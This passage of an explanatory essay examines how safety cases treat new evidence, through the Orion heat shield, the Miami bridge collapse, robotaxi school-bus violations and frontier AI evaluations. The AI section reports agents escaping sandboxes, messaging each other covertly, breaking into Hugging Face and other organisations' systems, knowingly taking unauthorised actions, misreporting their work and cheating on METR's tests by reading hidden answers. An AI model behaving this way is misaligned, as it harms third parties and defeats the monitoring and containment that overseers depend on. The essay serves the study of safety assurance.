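Other experts were divided. Scientific American's *Heat shield worries resurface as the Artemis II moon mission nears reentry* quotes Jud Ready, a materials expert at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who was confident in NASA's solution. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with a background in materials, sat in on the review team's meetings but still told reporters in late 2025 that he would be reluctant to fly. In January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited Olivas and Camarda to a meeting of more than three hours with the engineers, and let two journalists attend. Isaacman said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly. The meeting persuaded Olivas but not Camarda, who complained that he hadn't been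 allowed to present his own case.

### What the flight showed

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and landed safely nine days later. The landing alone is weak evidence about who was right, because a safe landing was likely whether the risk of a shield failure was 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Pope, one of the critics, had told Scientific American before the landing that the mission would probably succeed.

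The inspection afterwards is much better evidence. Hill told the safety panel that char had broken off the shield in about nine places, compared with more than 100 on Artemis I, according to Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). In October, NASA (2026) said further analysis had confirmed that the shield performed as expected.

This is strong evidence against Camarda's prediction about the new path. If the new path had made no difference to the early losses, and the damaged places were split between early and late in the same proportion as the larger pieces, about 40 damaged places should have appeared again. If the second shield was less permeable, as he said, the improvement is even harder to explain without the change of path.

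His criticism of the crack tool is harder to judge from the result, because a change of path can work even if the model behind it is crude, and one flight can't show how often it would work. The good result also doesn't show that the review was independent, since a dependent reviewer can be right too.

Artemis III will need its own evidence because NASA is making its heat shield from more permeable Avcoat and hopes to return to the longer flights through the atmosphere that Artemis II avoided. The undamaged permeable patches on Artemis I are better evidence about that shield than the success of Artemis II.

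### The bridge at Florida International University

On 15 March 2018, a 174-foot, 950-ton pedestrian bridge under construction in Miami fell onto the traffic below, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The NTSB determined that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the loads on a connection near one end of the span and that connection's strength.

FIGG had hired another engineering firm, Louis Berger, to review the design independently. The NTSB found that this review was inadequate and contributed to the collapse. Florida's transportation department had not qualified Louis Berger to do such work. According to the NTSB's final report, the firm made its own computer model, but only of the finished bridge. It did not analyse the connections between the members or the stages of construction, and the bridge failed at a connection during one of those stages. The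 reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that the time and budget agreed with FIGG didn't allow for it.

Louis Berger was a separate company with its own engineers and its own model, so it met several ordinary tests of independence. But the firm under review had hired it and agreed with it on the scope of the review, and the fatal error lay outside that scope. The NTSB later recommended that Florida require reviewers of such bridges to check the forces at every connection.

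Cracks appeared in the bridge three weeks before the collapse, then spread and got worse. Within days of the collapse they were 40 times larger than engineers commonly accept, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019). Cracks that size would be very unlikely if the connection were as strong as FIGG had calculated, so they were clear evidence against the calculation.

FIGG judged the cracks by the same calculations. At a 9 a.m. meeting on the day of the collapse, its engineers said their analysis showed no safety concern. One FIGG employee had photographed the cracks. According to ENR's account of the NTSB's findings, the engineer responsible for the design never looked at those photographs, although he had seen some from the contractor and said at the meeting that the cracks looked more significant in person.

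FIGG's remedy was to retighten the steel rods inside the cracked member. Nobody outside the firm checked that plan, and the NTSB also named the lack of an outside check as a contributing failure. The bridge collapsed just after the crew tightened the rods, while cars were waiting underneath at a red light.

Several organisations could have had the road closed. Equipment World's *NTSB* lists the state transportation department, the university, the building contractor and the construction inspection firm among those the investigators faulted for leaving it open. The state had delegated oversight of the project to the university, but its officials were still available for advice when problems arose. The university said it had relied on the professionals to warn it of any danger. With so many parties able to act, each could leave the decision to another. The cracks were reason enough to stop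 the traffic until somebody else had checked whether FIGG's calculations were right.

### What to ask about a review

The reviews in these cases differ in ways that the word "independent" hides.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | What they worked from | Was dissent published? | Could they stop operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian reactors, International Review Board | The regulator | Electrabel's tests and load figures | Yes | No, but the regulator could |
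| Hunterston B, ONR | The regulator's own staff and advisers | EDF's inspections and a separate forecast | Yes, the inspector's reservations | Yes |
| Orion, review team | NASA | NASA's tests and flight data | No | No |
| Florida bridge, Louis Berger | The designer | The design plans and its own model of the finished bridge | No | It had no role once the cracks appeared |

Whoever chooses the reviewers usually also decides what they may look at and for how long. Those limits can matter more than the reviewers' loyalties. Hill was ready to reject NASA's plan, and the engineer at Louis Berger wanted to do more than his firm's agreement covered. It is better for the regulator to choose the reviewer and set the task, as FANC did with Oak Ridge.

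A reader should also look for a list of what the reviewers accepted without checking, such as the Belgian board's note about the loads on the flakes. If a reviewer of the Florida bridge had written "connections not analysed" on the first page, anyone looking at the cracked connection three weeks before the collapse would have known that no outsider had checked it.

Dissent can improve a safety case, as the ninth expert's did in Belgium, but a team that has to agree unanimously on a text may settle on wording that hides a remaining doubt. Even if all the members agree, readers can't tell unless they can see the objections and the answers. Some secrecy is unavoidable where designs have military or commercial value (outside evaluators of AI laboratories face the same difficulty), but a summary of each objection rarely reveals a design.

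Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the operation, and everyone involved has to know who that person is. On the Florida bridge, the contract could have named one engineer, employed by neither the designer nor the contractor, who would have to close the road if a crack grew wider than a stated limit.

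## How do self-driving car safety cases use road data?

Developers of self-driving cars can't list every hazard in advance, because much of the danger comes from outside the car, such as roadworks that appeared overnight, a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road, or a school bus stopped around a bend. They simulate many such scenes, but have to assume how often each one happens and how the people in it behave. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* that new or contradictory information can undermine the safety case once the cars are in use.

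Developers can't drive enough miles beforehand to settle these assumptions. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the rule of three, a developer would need 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars cause fewer than one per 100 million. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that pace, 300 million miles would take nearly three years, and the company would replace the software many times in that time.

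### Safety cases that change with the evidence

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, proposed updating the safety case throughout a system's life and used an example from aviation. Engineers would repeatedly identify the assumptions that leave the most doubt, monitor them in operation, analyse what the data mean for the argument, and respond by changing the system or the safety case.

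UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, turned much of this into requirements. Its main tool is the safety performance indicator (SPI), a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind SPIs. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or in doubt, but a claim can also be false when its measurement hasn't crossed the threshold.

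### How an indicator works

A large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, so the developer starts by choosing one. Laxman and colleagues suggest asking experts how far they accept each bottom-level claim and how much information they have about it. In their example, a system that steers a car through construction zones, the experts' answers for the claim that the car detects obstacles early enough gave 0.3 for belief, 0.3 for disbelief and 0.4 for uncertainty. Engineers then look for defeaters for every claim with an uncertainty above 0.2, and attach indicators to the claims they can't settle without field data.

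The same arithmetic gives a belief of only 1.7% in the top claim because it multiplies the beliefs in five lower claims. Graydon and Holloway's warnings about numerical confidence apply to that figure, but a rough ranking is enough to decide where to put a monitor.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Suppose a developer measures how often its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus and claims a rate of at most one per million miles, but the cars do it five times in the first million. If the claim is true, the Poisson formula gives about a 0.4% chance of five or more violations. If the true rate is five per million miles, the chance is 56%, so the result is strong evidence against the claim.

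The developer should choose the trigger before seeing that result. Suppose the fleet drives two million miles a week and the developer checks the count after every million:

| Passes per million miles that trigger an alarm | False alarms per year if the true rate is 1 | Average wait for an alarm if the true rate is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 days |
| 4 | 2 | 10 days |
| 5 | 0.4 | 19 days |

A trigger of four cases looks like a fair compromise here. For a worse event, such as driving towards a child without braking, one should be enough.

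The developer then has to collect the data reliably and analyse each violation quickly. Ratiu and colleagues treat a violation as a hidden defect in the safety case, even if nobody gets hurt. If the developer's claim that children are safe relies on the cars staying behind the bus, five illegal passes remove that support whether or not a child was in the road.

Once engineers have found the cause, they can change the car, how it operates, or the safety case. Changing the car usually means new software or training data. Changing how it operates could mean lowering its speed, limiting it to a smaller area or, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. Engineers can also rewrite the claim, for example to allow five passes per million miles, but then they have to show that every claim that depends on it still holds. Otherwise they are only changing the limit to fit the measurements, as the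 builders at the Nicoll Highway did.

### Early warnings and crash counts

Lagging indicators count harm and near misses that have already happened. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as a backup system switching on unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Suppose, in the school-bus example, that one illegal pass in 1,000 would hit a child. At five passes per million miles, the fleet would hit a child about once in 200 million miles. A developer that counted only those collisions would wait nearly two years on average for the first one, but one that counted illegal passes could find the problem within days.

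Leading indicators are limited because the developer has to guess which events come before harm. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose additional indicators to check the leading ones. One flags any loss that happened without a violation lower down in the safety case, which means the leading indicators gave no warning. They describe their set as incomplete and don't test it on a fleet.

### The Cruise collision

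On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained in its recall report to NHTSA the next month that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was supposed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it assumes that nobody is under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause, reported that one camera still had the woman's legs in view, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

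Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so driving that far without one would provide little evidence about the assumption. Cruise could have tested it sooner with a leading indicator, such as how often cars misjudged the direction of a minor bump, or moved off after a collision without locating everyone involved.

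The recall covered 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after such a collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. A regulator with only those reports would have seen a pedestrian collision that another driver started, and would have had no reason to question what the car did after stopping. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

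### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new method interacted with these features so that a car would stop or slow for a school bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

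Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such passes and found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. So far, this is close to how an indicator should work, because the rising count led engineers to a cause within weeks and nobody got hurt.

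NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The car had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it, near children who were getting off. Given the fleet's mileage, NHTSA thought other such incidents were likely.

The schools' records did not fully fit Waymo's explanation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Waymo said the behaviour had appeared only with the August release, so any earlier case must have had another cause. In Austin, the school district counted 19 violations by late November, an average of 1.5 a week. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district complained that five had happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not have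 had the fix yet, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. The unfinished rollout could not explain the violations that brought the count to 24 in January, as reported in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a much better measure than violations per mile. Austin's violations come to 0.75 per million miles if they are divided by the two million miles that all of Waymo's cars drove each week. That rate would satisfy the claim in the invented example, but most of those miles were in other cities, and many were driven when no school bus was out.

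Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company's cars dealt with thousands of school buses a week and did better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Waymo's 24 violations in five months would come to roughly 50 in a full school year, or 0.5% of the human total. The comparison favours Waymo only if its cars made up more than 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and Peña didn't give that share. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tended not to reoffend after a ticket.

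### A second cause

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was picking up children. This time, the software initially responded correctly. The car was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

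The November fix could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this incident, because it dealt with cars that moved because they seemed to be in the way, and this one moved because a person gave it a wrong answer. An indicator would count both kinds of failure if it were tied to the broad claim that Waymo's cars stay stopped for school buses, but not if it were tied only to the August fault. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

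Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request. In December it collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals. Continuing to operate at school times while still gathering those data was hard to justify, because a temporary restriction would have protected children from failures whose causes nobody had found yet.

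Waymo did restrict its cars' operation because of a different fault. In 2026 it found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA recorded that all affected cars had those changes by 20 April.

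### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the school-bus recall had solved the problem. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA still listed it as open in early December.

Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so the recall didn't remove the problem, but it may still have reduced the weekly rate. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA counted incidents for the following 50 weeks, and schools were open for 35 of them, an even split between the two periods would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by about three-quarters. NHTSA hasn't given the numbers needed to calculate the actual change.

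Austin's early figures are also inconclusive. The district recorded five more violations in the roughly seven weeks between late November and mid-January. If its schools were open for five of those weeks, the old rate would have produced 7.5 violations on average, with a 24% chance of five or fewer.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply to NHTSA that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is better evidence of improvement, because if violations had continued in Austin at 1.5 a week, the chance of none in even three school weeks would be about 1%. However, a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first case Waymo found. Waymo could strengthen its argument by publishing every recorded pass, with the number of stopped buses its cars met and the software version in each car.

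### Does old mileage count for new software?

By July 2025, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles. According to Waymo, the school-bus fault first appeared in August, so none of those miles could have revealed it. Checking only the features that the update changed would not have been enough either, because the feature for not blocking buses was old and a change elsewhere in the software made it dangerous.

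Discarding all old mileage after every update would be too strict, because a typical update leaves most of the system unchanged and developers would never gather enough evidence about rare events. But even a small chance that an update made the system worse can push the expected rate over a safety limit. Suppose the old version made 0.5 illegal passes per million miles. An engineer is 90% sure that the update changes nothing relevant, but sees a 10% chance that it raises the rate to 10 per million. The average is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.45 per million, above the limit of one per million.

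If the new version then drives 500,000 miles without an illegal pass, the chance of the bad case falls from 10% to about 0.1% under Bayes' rule, and the average falls to 0.51. A limited release can therefore restore most of the value of the old mileage. Without the old record, the developer would need three million clean miles to support the same limit at 95% confidence. This works only if the new miles include the situation in question, so half a million miles during the summer holidays would provide no evidence about school buses. It also depends on the guess of 10 per million, because a smaller deterioration would take longer to detect.

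UL 4600 requires developers to link indicator data to the version they came from and to consider whether an update calls for different indicators. Without those links, nobody could calculate how the rate changed after a fix.

When a car has an incident on the road, the developer may claim that a new software version has fixed the cause. This is one of the accepted grounds for setting a result aside, but the developer should be able to reproduce the incident with the old software, show that the new version behaves correctly in the same scene and in variations of it, and then confirm the result on the road. Replaying a recording isn't enough, because the other road users in it won't react if the car does something different.

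NHTSA had stronger evidence of this kind in an earlier Waymo investigation, which covered 22 reports of minor collisions and odd driving. It closed the case in July 2025, citing its analysis of the data and two Waymo recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). One of those recalls, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), concerned software that Waymo had started replacing in November 2024, so the newer version had been on the road for about eight months when the case closed. By contrast, Waymo filed the school-bus recall 23 days after it finished installing the updated software, and that period included a school holiday.

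Even if a fix is well proven, the developer can set aside only the incidents whose cause it fixes, and only when assessing the new version. The developer should also keep a total of incidents across all versions, as Littlewood and Wright do for failed software tests. Otherwise each version starts with no incidents on record, and nobody will notice if the developer's fixes often fail.

### What the rules require

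US federal rules focus on reporting and recalls. They don't require a developer to submit a safety case before putting cars on the road, and UL 4600 is voluntary. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA received such a report and opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing what the agency described as minor injuries. The order doesn't cover an illegal pass with no crash, which may be why NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. Companies must also report and remedy safety defects, but that duty applies only after someone has decided that a defect exists.

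UN Regulation 157, which applies in many countries outside the US, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service, manage any gaps they find, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally, which would require a safety case and in-service monitoring and reporting.

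Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires ministers to assess how authorised self-driving vehicles perform on the road and to publish regular reports. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. For trials, developers can already use PAS 1881, a British specification for safety cases.

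## How do frontier AI safety cases treat incidents and failed predictions?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. No formula predicts what such a model will do the way the bar formula predicts how far a cable will stretch. Developers train a model on a huge amount of data, then test it to find out how it behaves. In place of an analytic model, their safety cases rely on the inference that a model that behaved acceptably in tests before release will behave acceptably in use.

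*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggests safety cases as one way to do this. In its 2024 sketches of such cases, Anthropic aims for an argument that others can check, rather than a proof, because a mathematical guarantee is probably out of reach. Ideally, the argument ends in an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

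Even a large test covers far fewer tasks than real use. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without taking any unauthorised actions. By the rule of three, its true rate of such actions is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If customers give it a million tasks a day, the test result is consistent with almost 300 unauthorised actions a day.

The test tasks may also be unrepresentative, since customers supply tools and problems the testers didn't anticipate. And a model, unlike a steel sample, may recognise a test and behave differently in it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Developers also release new models every few months, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

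### Inability, safeguards and disposition

Developers mainly use three kinds of argument, often in combination.

| Argument | Usual evidence | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the dangerous task | Testers try to make it succeed, and it fails | One success, perhaps with better tools or instructions |
| Safeguards would prevent the harm | Testers attack the safeguards and fail | A user, or the model itself, gets past them |
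| The model is disposed to behave safely | Good behaviour in tests, and a training method that should produce it | A harmful action that nobody asked for |

An inability argument fails if the model does the task even once, and repeated failures don't prove it because the testers may not have tried hard enough. The argument also stops holding as models improve. Disposition is the hardest of the three to test, because a model that always behaves well can give the same results as one that behaves well only when watched.

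*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what a disposition argument needs. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. The sketch makes four main claims: training has reached a point where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy; at that point, the system is wrong in only a small fraction of cases; that fraction will stay within a set limit during deployment; and errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

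Counting errors in the field could test the claim about drift directly. The claim about outcomes is more fragile, because one disastrous mistake would refute it even if the error rate were exactly as predicted. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a system that answers a million questions makes about 1,000 mistakes, so the argument works only where no single mistake could be disastrous.

### A criticism from safety engineers

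Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of its methods. They argue that the literature on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy, and treats a system as safe because its developer tested it and couldn't find a problem. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and testing it by firing birds at it is only one step in that process.

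They also criticise how some of the arguments are built. For example, one published template rests the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. They point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in other industries. That record doesn't support developers' own safety cases if they leave out the methods that produced it.

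Some of this is a matter of emphasis. Feakins and colleagues accept that Buhl and colleagues and some later writers briefly discuss the whole life of a system. Anthropic presented its documents as sketches of an argument's structure, and said that a full case would include far more detail on experiments and safeguards. A developer could also reply that engine designers know how a thicker blade affects the risk of failure, whereas nobody can reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so AI developers have to rely more on testing. The arguments remain weak, though this difference explains why.

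Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk from the start of development.

The incidents of 2026 support them on one important point, because the harm happened while developers were training and evaluating models, and a safety case about deployment wouldn't have covered those stages.

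### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out. They communicated through unapproved channels, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents running an unreleased research model did most of this, largely to find answers to the test.

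The incident contradicted a claim about safeguards, since OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. It also contradicted any claim that the models tended to stay within their assigned tasks. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that an action was probably unauthorised and took it anyway, while others refused to take part. A tester who sampled only a few runs could have concluded either that the agents would overstep their tasks or that they would refuse to. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the failure was one of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as of security.

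A third claim was that OpenAI would notice such behaviour. This depended on programs that monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI used these programs on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations discussed here.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier warnings. In late May, one team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, closed the known weaknesses and later rebuilt the service. The people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. Evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had reached the internet again by a new route.

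The July repair did not remove the cause of the result, so the result could not be set aside on that ground. The engineers had closed one way out of the sandbox, but the models still tended to look for another.

### What OpenAI paused, changed and resumed

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. On 18 August, OpenAI said many other workloads would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. By late August, some research was slowly resuming, and OpenAI now required chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluation in which the most capable models used tools.

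In September, an agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. This second escape contradicted what the company had expected of its repairs as well as of its models. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes stronger containment and includes a section on resuming frontier training. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access, and that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

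OpenAI's best evidence for its new monitoring is a retrospective test. OpenAI says that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But during its investigation, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve a monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. To the extent that the current monitors include those improvements, the test resembles the back analyses at Nicoll Highway, which matched the readings because they had been adjusted to match them. A fair test needs incidents that the monitors' designers haven't seen.

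OpenAI had used a similar test when it redeployed a model for long tasks after an earlier pause. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is reasonable evidence about known failures, but such a small set provides little evidence about new ones.

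OpenAI treated contrary evidence more simply with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead without permission more often. OpenAI cancelled the release, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The predecessor was already on the market, which made the decision easier than it would have been for a reactor operator.

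### Does a misconfigured evaluation count?

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company executive, says that Anthropic mainly blamed failures in its test setup and operations. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet.

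Whether this explanation justifies discounting the incidents depends on the claim. It gives some reason to do so if the claim is about the models' disposition. A soldier who fires at a target in what he believes is an exercise hasn't shown that he would fire at a real person. Anthropic could test the explanation by running the models in a sealed environment with convincing signs that the targets are real. The explanation gains support if the models stop when they see the signs, and fails if they carry on.

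For a claim about containment, the explanation is no excuse at all, because setting up the sandbox correctly is part of containing the model. The risk from testing has two factors:

chance of harm per evaluation = chance that the setup leaves a way out × chance that the model does harm if there is one

Suppose 1 evaluation in 100 is misconfigured, and the model does harm in 1 in 20 of those. The chance of harm is then 1 in 2,000 per evaluation. A developer that runs 10,000 evaluations should expect five incidents, but it will record none if it discards every misconfigured evaluation as invalid.

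OpenAI's related explanation was that its evaluations ran without the safeguards that protect its products. It later found that ChatGPT's production setup could reduce models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than 100-fold. That finding is relevant to a safety case for ChatGPT, whose claim doesn't cover the July conditions. But it has no bearing on whether the evaluations were safe to run, and Hugging Face suffered a real break-in.

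American government guidance now treats misconfiguration the same way. On 16 October, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should design their controls expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". The agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness caused by human error. They also define near misses, which include events that posed a foreseeable risk of an incident.

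The agencies exclude one group of events, those in which an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions. They treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't count these events as control incidents. That makes sense for studying a model's own tendencies, but a safety case that covers misuse has to count them somewhere else.

Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the delay was independent of any safety incident.

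### Three scores for one model

METR ran into a different problem in June 2026, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the break-in. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length, in hours of skilled human work, of tasks the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

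When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by accessing hidden information about the expected answers. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
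| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves two properly, fails two and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20% and its time horizon is under 20 hours. If the cheating runs are excluded, the rate is two out of four, or 50%, and the horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is over 20 hours.

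Discarding the runs isn't neutral when they come from a particular kind of task. METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This is sensible for measuring legitimate software skill, and because METR already had the rule, it can't be accused of choosing the most convenient figure. For an inability argument, however, it is the least cautious of the three options. A model that can't do a task but can get at the hidden answers has still shown a capability that matters for security. The NRC's rule for reactor steel favours credible data that are worse than the prediction, and a developer following the same principle couldn't base an inability argument on the 11.3-hour figure alone. The cheating is also evidence about the model's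 disposition, however it is scored.

METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. METR was candid about the figures, but its argument then depended on scores that OpenAI had supplied and on a trend, and a trend can't be used to identify the first model that departs from it.

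METR also found the cheating reassuring in one way. The model misbehaved openly, and OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents from its internal use, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Test results alone can't support a disposition argument, because a low rate of misbehaviour might only mean that the model hides it better. To address this, METR said that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

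When METR published this on 26 June, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages for over six weeks. The messaging developed during evaluations that lacked the monitoring METR praised. That monitoring covered internal deployments and hadn't failed there.

### A reassuring trial with older models

Many developers fear that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates risk in this area as "High" if a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

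A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices complete biology tasks in a real laboratory. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. The trial is better evidence than a written quiz because it included the manual work at which beginners tend to fail. Its result counts against any safety case or warning that assumed those models would make novices many times more successful.

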